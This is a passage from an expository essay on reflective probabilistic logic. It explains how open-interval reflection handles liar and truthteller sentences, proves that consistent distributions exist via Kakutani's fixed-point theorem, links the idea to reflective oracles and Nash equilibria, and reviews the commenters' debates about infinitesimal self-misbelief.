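The 0.3 and 0.7 split follows from ℙ(G) = 0.3, and no other split would work. Suppose the distribution gave each group probability 0.5 to represent not knowing which side of 0.3 the value is on. By the liar equation, ℙ(G) would be 0.5. Open-interval reflection would then require the distribution to give probability 1 to P('G') being above 0.3, so "it is below 0.3" would have probability 0, contradicting the 0.5 we supposed.

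Narrower intervals don't change the weights. With 0.299999 and 0.300001 as the bounds, the first group still has weight 0.3 and the second has 0.7. Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite list of these requirements on P('G'). If the narrowest interval on the list runs from 0.2999 to 0.3001, P('G') can be 0.29995 in the first group and exactly 0.3 in the second. But the full list contains intervals of every width, and for any ordinary number below 0.3, some interval on the list excludes it. So in the first group, P('G') must be below 0.3 by less than any ordinary fraction, which is possible because worlds can contain infinitesimal numbers.

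The distribution also represents its own uncertainty about P('G') almost exactly. Let B be the sentence P('G') < 0.3. Since ℙ(B) = 0.3, the distribution assigns probability 1 to P('B') being between 0.2999 and 0.3001.

Someone outside the system who knows that ℙ(G) = 0.3 can tell that the English sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%" is false, because 0.3 is not less than 0.3. The distribution assigns a probability of only 0.7 to the sentence being false, because it does not assign probability 1 to ℙ(G) being exactly 0.3.

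### Why exact self-knowledge is optional

Measurement has a similar limitation, since an instrument with finite precision can confirm a true strict inequality but not an equality. Suppose a rod is slightly longer than one metre. An instrument whose margin of error is less than half the excess can show this, because every length consistent with its reading is more than a metre. If the rod is exactly one metre long, no instrument with a nonzero margin of error can show that it is. Every reading is also consistent with a rod that is slightly too short, so the instrument can't even show that the rod is at least a metre long.

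One of the draft's authors, replying in the comments, drew an analogy with computer code, where it is unwise to test floating-point numbers for exact equality. In many programming languages, testing whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 returns "false" because the computer rounds the numbers it stores. Programmers usually test whether two such numbers differ by less than some small tolerance. The analogy is imperfect because a stored number has a fixed precision, while the distribution can know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small.

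The principle doesn't ban exact self-knowledge, though such comparisons can make it look as if it does. In the same reply, the author wrote that "you can't say 'P is exactly 70%'", and the *Walkthrough* likewise describes sentences of the extended language as unable to assert an exact probability. Taken literally, both remarks go too far. P('φ') = 0.7 is a sentence of the language, and if ℙ(φ) = 0.7, assigning probability 1 to that sentence is compatible with every interval that the principle requires. Exact reflection required such certainty for every φ. Open-interval reflection doesn't require it for any φ, and whether it is possible depends on φ and on the other probabilities the distribution assigns.

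For a logical truth such as 0 = 0, exact certainty about its probability can be harmless. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* states without proof that some coherent distribution satisfies open-interval reflection and also gives probability 1 to the statement that it is coherent. (The impossibility in the title concerns coherence and a further principle together.) Coherence requires logical truths to have probability exactly 1, so that distribution is certain that P('0 = 0') = 1, which is more than the open intervals around 1 require. It is also certain that P('G') and P('not G') add up to exactly 1, even when G is the 30% sentence and the distribution can't be certain of either probability.

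Whether ℙ can be certain of a sentence's exact probability can depend on that probability as well as on the sentence. A truthteller S with threshold p is an example. If ℙ(S) = 1, certainty that P('S') = 1 is consistent with certainty of S. If ℙ(S) = p, certainty that P('S') = p would make S certainly false, so ℙ(S) would have to be 0.

The distribution can never assign probability 1 to an exact value of P('G') for the liar sentence G. If it assigned probability 1 to P('G') = r for some r other than p, it would contradict the probability 1 it assigns to P('G') lying in a narrow interval around p that excludes r. If it assigned probability 1 to P('G') = p, it would also assign probability 1 to G being false, so ℙ(G) would be 0 instead of p. It can still assign the true value a probability below 1. With p = 0.3, the statement P('G') = 0.3 has probability at most 0.7, because it holds only in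 worlds where G is false.

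## Why a consistent assignment exists once the bounds are open

Open-interval reflection has to hold for every sentence of the extended language at once, and sentences can cause a contradiction together even if none of them refers to itself. For example, take a pair of sentences with

A ↔ P('B') < 1/2,

B ↔ P('A') ≥ 1/2.

A version of the diagonal lemma for two formulas supplies such pairs. Under exact reflection, no probabilities for A and B work. If ℙ(B) is below 1/2, then ℙ(A) = 1 and therefore ℙ(B) = 1. If ℙ(B) is 1/2 or more, then ℙ(A) = 0 and therefore ℙ(B) = 0. Such loops can have any length, and there are infinitely many, so checking them one at a time cannot establish consistency. The draft's fixed-point theorem handles them all together. The liar alone is enough to show how the theorem works.

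### The gap in the liar's graph

If someone proposes a probability r for the liar with threshold 0.3, exact reflection replaces r with 1 or 0, as before.

Open-interval reflection does the same unless r is exactly 0.3. When r is 0.3, it doesn't settle whether G is true, so a distribution can divide its weight in any proportion between worlds where G is true and worlds where G is false.

| Proposed value r | Exact reflection requires | Open-interval reflection permits |
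|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 1 | only 1 |
| exactly 0.3 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 0.3 | 0 | only 0 |

A graph of this has r on the horizontal axis and the resulting value on the vertical axis. A fixed point is a value of r at which the graph meets the diagonal, the line where the two values are equal. Under exact reflection, the graph is at height 1 for r below 0.3 and at height 0 from 0.3 onward, so the diagonal passes between the two pieces without meeting either. Open-interval reflection adds a vertical segment at r = 0.3 that joins the pieces, and the diagonal crosses this segment at height 0.3. The diagonal meets the graph nowhere else, so 0.3 is the only fixed point.

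If a graph has one height for each r and that height changes continuously with r, the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay on formal theories of truth, applies the theorem to a logic in which sentences have degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and the negation of a sentence with degree v has degree 1 − v. The liar's graph is then a straight line that falls from 1 to 0 and meets the diagonal at 1/2. The same method finds consistent degrees for any finite set of sentences, as long as the degree of each depends continuously on the degrees of the others. But a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has degree 0" brings the paradox back, because its graph jumps from height 1 at r = 0 to height 0 everywhere else, and so misses the diagonal.

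A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* had seen a physical version of the continuous case. They short-circuited a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and suspected it might oscillate, but it settled at a voltage between those for 0 and 1. A real gate's output voltage falls steeply but continuously as the input voltage rises.

The probabilistic liar's graph still drops straight from 1 to 0 at the threshold, without such a slope. Open-interval reflection only adds the vertical line between the two values.

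### What a closed graph is

Consider the proposed values 0.2, 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on. They get as close to 0.3 as one likes without reaching it. Each is below 0.3, so each has the required value 1, and the graph contains the points

(0.2, 1), (0.29, 1), (0.299, 1), (0.2999, 1), …

These points approach (0.3, 1). A graph is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The graph for exact reflection isn't closed, because its only point at r = 0.3 is (0.3, 0). The graph for open-interval reflection contains (0.3, 1), since it permits every value at r = 0.3. It also contains (0.3, 0), which the points approach when r decreases toward 0.3, as in 0.4, 0.31, 0.301.

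Besides having a closed graph, the rule must permit every value between any two it permits at the same r. Suppose that at r = 0.3 it permitted only 0 and 1. The graph would contain both limits and be closed, but the diagonal would still pass between them without meeting the graph. Mixing distributions provides the values in between. If one distribution satisfies the interval statements and gives G probability 1, and another satisfies them and gives G probability 0, a mixture with weights 0.3 and 0.7 also satisfies them and gives G probability 0.3.

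Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem generalizes these observations. On the interval from 0 to 1, it applies to a rule that assigns each r a set F(r) of permitted values. If every F(r) is non-empty and has no gaps, and the graph of the rule is closed, then some r belongs to its own set F(r).

### From one sentence to all of them

The general proof replaces the number r with a whole distribution. The sentences of the language can be listed as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, so a distribution is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a space with one dimension for each sentence.

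Let ℙ be any coherent distribution that respects T, whether or not it has accurate beliefs about itself. The interval statements of ℙ are the statements of the form a < P('φ') < b, with a and b rational, that are true of ℙ, meaning that a < ℙ(φ) < b. Let F(ℙ) be the set of all coherent distributions ℚ that respect T and assign probability 1 to each of these statements.

A distribution ℚ in F(ℙ) describes ℙ accurately to within any margin of error, but it may not describe itself accurately. For instance, if ℙ(G) = 0.9 for the 30% liar G, every ℚ in F(ℙ) assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('G') is above 0.8. That statement implies that G is false, so ℚ(G) = 0. The theorem therefore has to show that some ℙ belongs to F(ℙ). Such a distribution assigns probability 1 to all true interval statements about itself, which is what open-interval reflection requires.

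The general form of Kakutani's theorem requires the space to be compact and convex. It also requires the rule F to have a closed graph, and F(ℙ) to be non-empty and convex for every ℙ. The *Walkthrough* sketches how the draft checks these conditions.

Compactness means that every infinite sequence of coherent distributions has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to another coherent distribution. Without compactness, a search for a fixed point could approach something outside the space. For example, halving has no fixed point among the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because its only fixed point is 0. To find a convergent subsequence, we divide the range of probabilities for φ₁ into finitely many small pieces. Infinitely many distributions in the sequence must assign φ₁ a probability in the same piece. We keep those distributions and repeat with smaller pieces and more sentences.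 The limit is coherent because each condition for coherence is an equation involving at most three probabilities, and such equations still hold in the limit.

A space is convex if any mixture of two of its members is also a member. Convexity rules out spaces with holes, such as a circle, where a quarter turn moves every point and so has no fixed point. The set of coherent distributions is convex because a mixture of two probability measures over worlds is another such measure. The space in the theorem contains all coherent distributions that respect T, including those that violate the condition "if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1". A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* correctly objected that this condition does not define a convex set, but the theorem's space is not restricted to distributions that satisfy it. For a fixed ℙ, the set F(ℙ) is also convex, since if two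 distributions assign probability 1 to a statement, so does any mixture of them.

ℙ can belong to F(ℙ) only if F(ℙ) is non-empty. To show that it is, take any structure that satisfies T, and let P('φ') have the value ℙ(φ) for every φ. All the interval statements of ℙ are true in the resulting world, so the distribution that gives this world weight 1 belongs to F(ℙ). If the structure lacks some of the values, rational numbers close to them satisfy any finite number of the interval statements. The compactness theorem of logic, under which a set of sentences has a world if each of its finite subsets does, then gives a world for all of them. Liar sentences don't prevent this, because ℙ and ℚ are separate. Each liar sentence is true or false in this world, and ℚ doesn't yet have to give it the same probability as ℙ.

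The construction assumes that T leaves the values of P open. In the draft, T is written in the original language, which has no symbol P. One proposal in the comments for allowing axioms about P in T was to require only that T be consistent with the interval statements of every coherent distribution. Set theory passes this test even if its axiom for forming subsets allows formulas that contain P. An axiom that fixes particular probabilities can fail it, because most coherent distributions have other values. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* replaces the symbol P with a formula that defines the distribution. It also calls non-emptiness the crucial condition, since the base theory may already prove facts about whatever the formula defines.

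The last condition, that F has a closed graph, is the only one that depends on the bounds being open. Suppose that distributions ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … converge to ℙ, that ℚ₁, ℚ₂, … converge to ℚ, and that each ℚₙ belongs to F(ℙₙ). The graph is closed if ℚ must then belong to F(ℙ). Let a < ℙ(φ) < b.

1. There is some room between ℙ(φ) and each endpoint, so from some n onwards ℙₙ(φ) also lies strictly between a and b.
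2. From that n onwards, ℚₙ assigns probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b, because this is an interval statement of ℙₙ.
3. A sequence of numbers that are all 1 from some point on has the limit 1, so ℚ assigns probability 1 to the statement too.

With closed bounds, step 1 fails. If ℙ(φ) is exactly a, the values ℙₙ(φ) can approach a from below, as 0.2, 0.29, 0.299, … approach 0.3. Then no ℚₙ has to assign probability 1 to P('φ') ≥ a, so ℚ need not either, although the closed rule requires it to. The other conditions also hold for closed bounds.

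Kakutani proved his theorem for finite-dimensional spaces. A commenter pointed out that the draft needs the infinite-dimensional version, due to Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg, and another found the exact statement in a textbook. Neither version gives a method for finding the fixed point or settles whether anyone can define or compute one. Repeatedly replacing a value with the one it requires fails even for the 30% liar, where a first guess of 0.29 leads to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

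### Truth-tellers and mutual reference

For a truthteller S, where S ↔ P('S') > p and p is strictly between 0 and 1, the two horizontal lines on either side of the graph's vertical segment swap places. The diagonal now meets the graph at 0, p and 1, the three values that the principle allows.

For each of the values 0, p and 1, some distribution satisfies open-interval reflection for the whole language and gives the truthteller S that value. The graph shows only that none of these values contradicts itself, which leaves open whether some other sentence rules one out. To show that none does, the existence proof can be repeated with the condition ℙ(S) = v added to the definition of the space, where v is 0, p or 1. The smaller space is still compact and convex, so it remains only to check that F(ℙ) contains some ℚ in that space. If v = 1, the interval statements of ℙ include P('S') > p, so every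 ℚ in F(ℙ) has ℚ(S) = 1 and is in the smaller space. The case v = 0 is similar. If v = p, the interval statements are satisfied by some worlds with P('S') above p and others with P('S') at or below p. Giving the worlds above p a total weight of p makes ℚ(S) = p.

For the pair A and B from the start of this section, the principle leaves one choice of probabilities:

1. If ℙ(B) < 1/2, the distribution is certain of A. With ℙ(A) = 1 it is certain that P('A') is above 1/2, and so certain of B. That contradicts ℙ(B) < 1/2.
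2. If ℙ(B) > 1/2, the distribution is certain that A is false. With ℙ(A) = 0 it is certain that P('A') is below 1/2, and so that B is false. That contradicts ℙ(B) > 1/2.
3. So ℙ(B) = 1/2. If ℙ(A) were above 1/2, B would have probability 1, and if ℙ(A) were below 1/2, B would have probability 0. So ℙ(A) = 1/2 as well.

Using "<" in one sentence and "≥" in the other doesn't affect these values. The choice determines which sentences are true in a world where P('A') or P('B') is exactly 1/2, but the distribution doesn't have to assign probability 1 to such worlds.

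The principle doesn't determine the probability of "A and B". It would be 1/4 if A and B were independent, but it can be anything from 0 to 1/2. For each value, some worlds satisfy all the interval statements and have P('A') and P('B') on the required sides of 1/2, so a suitable mixture exists.

### Matching pennies

Game theorists had met the same problem much earlier. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the opponent wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the matcher is going to play heads, the opponent predicts this and plays tails, but the matcher predicts that and plays tails instead. One player would always switch, so no pair of definite choices is consistent.

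The usual solution is to let players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The matcher's best response is heads if the opponent plays heads with probability above 1/2, and tails if that probability is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the matcher is indifferent, so playing heads with any probability is a best response. The graph of the matcher's best responses therefore has the same vertical segment as the graph of the truthteller, and the opponent's graph has the shape of the liar's. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability 1/2. If B stands for "the matcher plays heads" and A for "the opponent plays heads", this is the solution for the pair of sentences. In 1950 John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has such an equilibrium.

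In 2013 a commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proposed making the connection with Nash equilibria explicit by treating each player in a game as a procedure that uses P to work out the expected payoff of every available action and then takes the best one. The commenter stated that the players' actions would form a Nash equilibrium, and believed that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective distribution that makes the players play it, but had not yet worked carefully through a proof of this second claim. With three or more players, the first claim seems to need a further assumption. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, but open-interval reflection lets a distribution correlate the other players' actions, as it can with A and B. A player's best action may depend on that correlation.

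Fallenstein and colleagues make independence part of the definition. They replace the distribution with an oracle, a device that programs can consult for answers they could not compute themselves. A program can query the oracle about whether some program M, which may also use the oracle, returns 1 with a probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, and separate answers are independent. The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem, with the same closed-graph step as the proof for distributions: if M's probability of returning 1 is above p in the limit, it is above p from some point in the sequence onwards.

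The oracle version of the liar is a program that asks an oracle whether it will return 1 with probability above 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the case where random answers are allowed. With 0.3 in place of 0.5, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7, so that the program returns 1 with probability 0.3. The reflective distribution gives the same weights to the two groups of worlds for the 30% sentence, although its weights are degrees of belief rather than frequencies of answers.

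To play a game with two actions, 0 and 1, a player in this setting builds a program that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

where u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The player asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. For the matcher, if a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and heads as action 1, the formula reduces to the probability that the opponent plays heads. The paper proves that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers these questions correctly in the sense defined above. It also proves the converse that the 2013 commenter had expected, for oracles: every equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle.

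Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game whose equilibria supply suitable oracle answers for a finite set of questions, provided that programs ask only questions in the set and each program consults the oracle a limited number of times. For n questions and at most B consultations per program, the game has n(2B + 1) players. The liar program asks one question once, so three players are enough. In these finite cases, any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria will find the oracle's probabilities.

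### Many solutions

Open-interval reflection can have several solutions for the same reason that a game can have several equilibria. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. The equilibria are for both to keep left, both to keep right, or both to choose at random with equal probabilities. The corresponding sentences are C ↔ P('D') ≥ 1/2 and D ↔ P('C') ≥ 1/2, and open-interval reflection permits their probabilities to be (0, 0), (1, 1) or (1/2, 1/2).

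Reflective distributions can also differ for reasons unrelated to self-reference. If T is Peano arithmetic, the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" can have any probability from 0 to 1 in a reflective distribution. Coherence doesn't determine its probability, and open-interval reflection only requires the distribution to be accurate about that probability, whatever it is.

An average of two reflective distributions may not be reflective. For a truthteller S with threshold 1/2, one reflective distribution has ℙ(S) = 1 and another has ℙ(S) = 0. An equal mixture of the two is coherent and gives S probability 1/2. Open-interval reflection would then require the mixture to assign probability 1 to P('S') being between 0.4 and 0.6, but it assigns probability 1/2 to P('S') being above 0.9.

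*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* singles out one solution by going through the list of sentences in order. It keeps the solutions that give the first sentence the lowest probability, then from these keeps the ones that give the second sentence the lowest probability, and so on. A lowest value always exists because the set of solutions is closed. The result depends on the order of the list. If the truthteller S comes first, it gets probability 0, and if "not S" comes first, S gets probability 1.

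For players in a game, choosing an oracle also chooses an equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle in this way for players who learn about one another over an infinitely long game. Each player's beliefs about the others depend on the others' beliefs about that player, and the oracle determines one fixed point of these beliefs that all the players know. Mixed equilibria arise even though Bayesian reasoning does not require any player to randomise.

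## How the distribution can be wrong about itself

Open-interval reflection makes the distribution assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P('φ') < b, but the distribution can also assign probability 1 to some false ones. A statement about P is true here if it holds when P('φ') means the actual probability ℙ(φ). For example, "P('φ') < 0.7" is true if ℙ(φ) = 0.6 and false if ℙ(φ) = 0.7. Every coherent distribution that satisfies the principle has some false beliefs about its own probabilities, but it is wrong about their values by at most an infinitesimal.

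### Which beliefs have to be true

Open-interval reflection and coherence together imply a closed converse, which limits these errors. For all rational a and b,

if ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

Statements with strict bounds have a weaker guarantee. If P('φ') lies strictly between a and b, it also lies in the closed interval [a, b], so a strict statement with positive probability still implies a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b. Such a statement can be false only if ℙ(φ) equals a or b.

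The distribution can be wrong about how P('φ') compares with a rational number q only if ℙ(φ) is exactly q, because otherwise it assigns probability 1 to the correct answer. For each sentence φ there is at most one such q, and if ℙ(φ) is irrational there is none.

The 0.3 liar shows that mistakes can happen at this one number. Since ℙ(G) = 0.3, the statement P('G') < 0.3 is false, yet the liar equation gives it probability 0.3. So the converse fails if its bounds are strict. With a = −1 and b = 0.3, the distribution gives positive probability to a < P('G') < b, but ℙ(G) = b.

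The strict version still fails if we trust a strict statement only when its probability reaches some cutoff below 1, rather than whenever it is positive. For a cutoff of 0.99, the liar with threshold 0.99 is a counterexample, because "P('G') < 0.99" has probability 0.99 and is false. For any other cutoff below 1, a liar with a high enough threshold is a counterexample.

The remaining version requires certainty: if ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1, then a < ℙ(φ) < b. Abram Demski proposed it in the comments under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. He argued that if ℙ(φ) lay outside the interval from a to b, the distribution would also assign probability 1 to P('φ') lying in another interval that doesn't overlap the first, and no coherent distribution can do both. Christiano replied that the argument fails if ℙ(φ) is exactly a or b. Every open interval around an endpoint overlaps the interval from a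 to b, so the distribution can assign probability 1 to both. The argument therefore shows only that a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

### False certainties

The liar with threshold 1 shows that Demski's version is false, not just that his proof has a gap. Here G ↔ P('G') < 1, and open-interval reflection implies that ℙ(G) = 1. By the liar equation, ℙ(P('G') < 1) = 1. The distribution therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that its probability for G is below 1, when that probability is exactly 1. For every rational number r < 1, such as 0.999999, it also assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('G') > r, which is true. G also refutes the two-way rule with strict bounds.

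Something similar happens at the other end of the range. Let Z be a sentence with

Z ↔ P('Z') = 0.

The sentence Z is equivalent to the statement P('Z') = 0. If ℙ(Z) were positive, it would be greater than 1/n for some whole number n. The distribution would then assign probability 1 to P('Z') > 1/n, which implies that Z is false, so ℙ(Z) would be 0. This is a contradiction, so ℙ(Z) = 0. The statement P('Z') = 0 is therefore true, but it also has probability 0 because it is equivalent to Z.

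What does the distribution believe about P('Z') instead? For every n, it is certain that P('Z') lies between −1/n and 1/n, and it is certain that P('Z') isn't 0. If it is also certain that no probability is negative, it is certain that P('Z') is positive and below 1/n for every n. (With "≤ 0" in place of "= 0" in the sentence, the result doesn't depend on this extra assumption.)

One commenter worried that the threshold-1 case hid a worse problem. We can prove that ℙ(G) = 1. If the system could prove the matching statement P('G') = 1, it could also prove that G is false, because G is equivalent to P('G') < 1. Then "not G" would be a theorem with probability 0, which no coherent distribution allows.

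Christiano's answer was that we can prove this but the system can't. Our proof supposes that ℙ(G) is below 1 and concludes that the distribution is certain of this. To copy that step, the system would need to have as a premise

if P('G') < 1, then P('P('G') < 1') = 1.

Benja Fallenstein pointed out in the same discussion that it isn't obvious where this premise would come from. The distribution assigns probability 1 to T and to many statements that put numerical bounds on P('φ') for particular sentences φ. The premise is a conditional that connects one value of P with another. If T and the bounds implied it, then by the commenter's argument they would also imply "not G". But by coherence everything they imply has probability 1, and "not G" has probability 0, so they don't imply the premise. They are also consistent with one another, since the worlds in which all of them hold have a total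 weight of 1.

### Why the worlds contain infinitesimals

Another commenter described the 30% sentence to a friend who studied physics, and the friend suggested that the belief about its probability ought to be "like a delta function around 30%", an infinitely narrow spike. This is nearly right, but a spike on the ordinary number line would put all the weight on exactly 0.3. Then "P('G') < 0.3" would have probability 0 instead of the required 0.3.

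To find out where this 0.3 goes, we need countable additivity, which implies that if each set in an infinite list of sets of worlds has weight 0, then all of them together have weight 0. We can use it for any coherent distribution because, by the compactness theorem of logic, the probabilities of sentences always extend to a countably additive measure on worlds. Let G be the 0.3 liar.

1. For every n, the distribution is certain that P('G') > 0.3 − 1/n. So the worlds in which P('G') is at most 0.3 − 1/n have weight 0.
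2. By countable additivity, the worlds in which this happens for at least one n also have weight 0.
3. The worlds in which G is true have weight 0.3. Taking away a set of weight 0 leaves a set of weight 0.3.
4. In each of the worlds that are left, P('G') is below 0.3 but above 0.3 − 1/n for every n.

No ordinary number fits the description in step 4, so in these worlds P('G') falls short of 0.3 by an infinitesimal.

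A world with infinitesimals also has infinitely large whole numbers. Suppose T proves, as ordinary mathematics does, that for every positive number d there is a whole number k with 1/k < d. If d is the infinitesimal shortfall, k can't be 1, 2, 3 or any other number you could reach by counting, so it must be larger than all of them. Logicians call structures with such numbers nonstandard models. Every consistent theory of arithmetic has them, so these worlds satisfy all of T's axioms.

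The 0.3 liar puts infinitesimals in worlds with a total probability of 30%. In the other 70%, P('G') could be exactly 0.3. The threshold-1 liar puts them in worlds with a total probability of 1, because the distribution assigns probability 1 to P('G') being below 1 and the same four steps then apply. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses the threshold-1 liar to prove that every coherent distribution that satisfies open-interval reflection gives probability 0 to any set of standard theories. The paper defines a standard theory as a world that contains all the truths about the ordinary whole numbers and in which the statements about P match some function from sentences to ordinary real numbers.

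The distribution therefore assigns probability 0 to an exact description of itself. Take the ordinary whole numbers, and let P('φ') have the value ℙ(φ) for every φ. The resulting world describes ℙ exactly, so the statement P('G') = 1 is true in it, where G is the threshold-1 liar. But ℙ gives that statement probability 0.

The distribution can still be right about arithmetic. The existence proof allows T to be any consistent theory in the original language, so T can contain every true sentence about the whole numbers, and ℙ then gives all of them probability 1. A nonstandard model can agree with the ordinary numbers on all of these sentences.

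### Two ways of adding up

Campbell-Moore discusses a condition, N-additivity, that would exclude nonstandard numbers. It requires the probability that some whole number has a given property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers 0, 1, …, n has it. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved that a coherent distribution meets this condition exactly when it comes from a countably additive measure on structures whose whole numbers are the ordinary ones.

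The threshold-1 liar violates N-additivity by the largest possible margin. Say that a positive whole number k has property B if P('G') < 1 − 1/k. The distribution assigns probability 1 to P('G') being below 1. T proves that any number below 1 is also below 1 − 1/k for some k, so the distribution also assigns probability 1 to some k having B. Yet for each particular k, it assigns probability 1 to P('G') > 1 − 1/k, which implies that k doesn't have B. The probability that at least one of the first n positive whole numbers has B is therefore 0 for every n. N-additivity requires this probability to approach 1 as n grows, but its limit is 0.

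This is consistent, though it looks like a contradiction. Deriving a contradiction would require combining infinitely many certainties, one for each k, and a proof can use only finitely many premises. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent, and an ω-inconsistent theory can be consistent in the usual sense.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* keeps the ordinary numbers by giving up countable additivity. Let T₀ contain every sentence that belongs to all standard theories, and let ℙ be a reflective distribution that respects T₀. For each sentence φ, give the set of standard theories that contain φ the weight ℙ(φ). Each set gets only one weight, because if φ and ψ belong to exactly the same standard theories, T₀ proves that they are equivalent, so ℙ(φ) = ℙ(ψ). The weights are finitely additive and satisfy a version of open-interval reflection.

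All the weight can now be on ordinary numbers because the distribution is only finitely additive. A finitely additive lottery over the whole numbers can give each number probability 0 and the whole set probability 1, which is impossible under countable additivity. For every n, the set of numbers above n then has probability 1, although no number belongs to all of these sets. Similarly, for the threshold-1 liar, the standard theories in which P('G') lies between 1 − 1/n and 1 have weight 1 for every n, but no standard theory has P('G') in that range for every n.

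So we can avoid infinitesimals by accepting an unusual rule for adding probabilities. This changes how we represent the distribution's beliefs but not the probability of any sentence, so the distribution is still mistakenly certain that P('G') is below 1.

### Whether the beliefs are really mistaken

Fallenstein suggested in the comments a way to see these beliefs as correct. There are only countably many sentences and rational bounds, so countable additivity applies to all of them together. As a result, in every world outside a single set of weight 0, P('φ') differs from ℙ(φ) by at most an infinitesimal for every sentence φ. In these worlds, ℙ(φ) is the standard part of P('φ'), meaning the ordinary number infinitely close to it.

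Fallenstein imagines that one of these worlds is the true one. P('φ') in that world is then the true probability of φ, and ℙ(φ) is that probability rounded to the nearest ordinary number. On this view the distribution is right about the threshold-1 liar, since the true probability is slightly below 1 and only the rounded value is 1. For the 0.3 liar, the distribution assigns probability 0.3 to the unrounded value being slightly below 0.3.

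To explain why the real world might contain such numbers, Fallenstein imagines an agent that calculates an endless series of approximations to its probabilities. If its successive values for G are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, each is below 1 but their limit is 1. If P stands for the whole series and ℙ for the limit, it makes sense to put P('G') just below 1. Fallenstein calls this explanation "rather handwavy", and it relies on a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that one can prove exists but can't construct explicitly.

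The rounding is rigorous and has proved useful. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* defines its distribution by listing the sentences of one suitable world and taking the standard part of the probabilities in it. But this answers the charge of error by slightly changing what the beliefs are about. The draft introduced P as a name for ℙ. On Fallenstein's view, P names the unrounded probabilities and ℙ is a rounded copy of them, so the beliefs are true because they describe the unrounded values.

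The supposedly true world also has probability 0, as does every other world. Christiano guessed as much in the comments, and another participant sketched a proof. Take any sentence φ with positive probability, and choose a rational number p between one third and two thirds of ℙ(φ). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to

φ and P('φ and ψ') < p.

By the same reasoning as for the liar, ℙ(φ and ψ) must be p. If it were lower, the distribution would assign probability 1 to its being below p, and "φ and ψ" would have the full probability of φ, which is more than p. If it were higher, the distribution would assign probability 1 to its being above p, and "φ and ψ" would have probability 0. So ψ divides the worlds in which φ is true into two parts, each with less than two thirds of their weight. We can divide each part again, any number of times. After k divisions, a single world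 lies in only one part, so its weight is less than (2/3)ᵏ. This holds for every k, so its weight must be 0.

This doesn't count against Fallenstein's view, because a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 also has probability 0 of being any particular number. But it means that the 30% of the measure in which the 0.3 liar is true can't consist of a few odd worlds.

### Demski's objection

Demski's proposal for a strict converse came out of a broader objection. He was the commenter who worried that a distribution might satisfy the one-way principle trivially, by being certain of every strict bound. Open-interval reflection looked to him like the principle of a "glut" theory, his term for one that counts too many sentences as true. He called theories that count too few "gap" theories.

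Logicians usually judge a glut theory by how many sentences still satisfy the missing converse, "if True('A'), then A". Demski complained that the draft proved no result of this kind. Christiano replied that coherence rules out the trivial solution and yields the closed converse, and that losing exact comparisons was a modest limitation.

The reply to the charge of triviality is conclusive, and Demski accepted it. He had found a real glut, though a much smaller one than he feared. After Christiano corrected his strict converse, Demski noted that the system contains more ">" statements than are strictly true. Each ">" in the system's conclusions should be read as "greater than or equal to". Read this way, every certainty about bounds is true.

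Christiano added that there is a matching gap, because the system assigns probability 1 to fewer "≥" statements than are true. For the threshold-1 liar, "P('G') < 1" is false and has probability 1, while "P('G') ≥ 1" is true and has probability 0. Each statement is the negation of the other, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and an excess of "<" statements means a shortage of "≥" statements. This is how the system avoids the liar paradox. If it had a glut of both kinds of statement, it would be incoherent.

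The closed converse also gives Demski what he asked for, a class of sentences on which the missing direction holds. This large class contains all statements with closed bounds and every strict comparison of P('φ') with a number other than ℙ(φ) itself. The draft would have been clearer if its first version had included the converse. Two other readers also asked for more on that direction or found its derivation unclear, and one of them had raised several points directly with Christiano and his co-authors.

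Whether the remaining errors are as modest as Christiano thought depends on what the probabilities are used for. One of his open questions in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* is which bad beliefs coherence and reflection are enough to rule out. One kind that these two conditions allow had already come up in the comments under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

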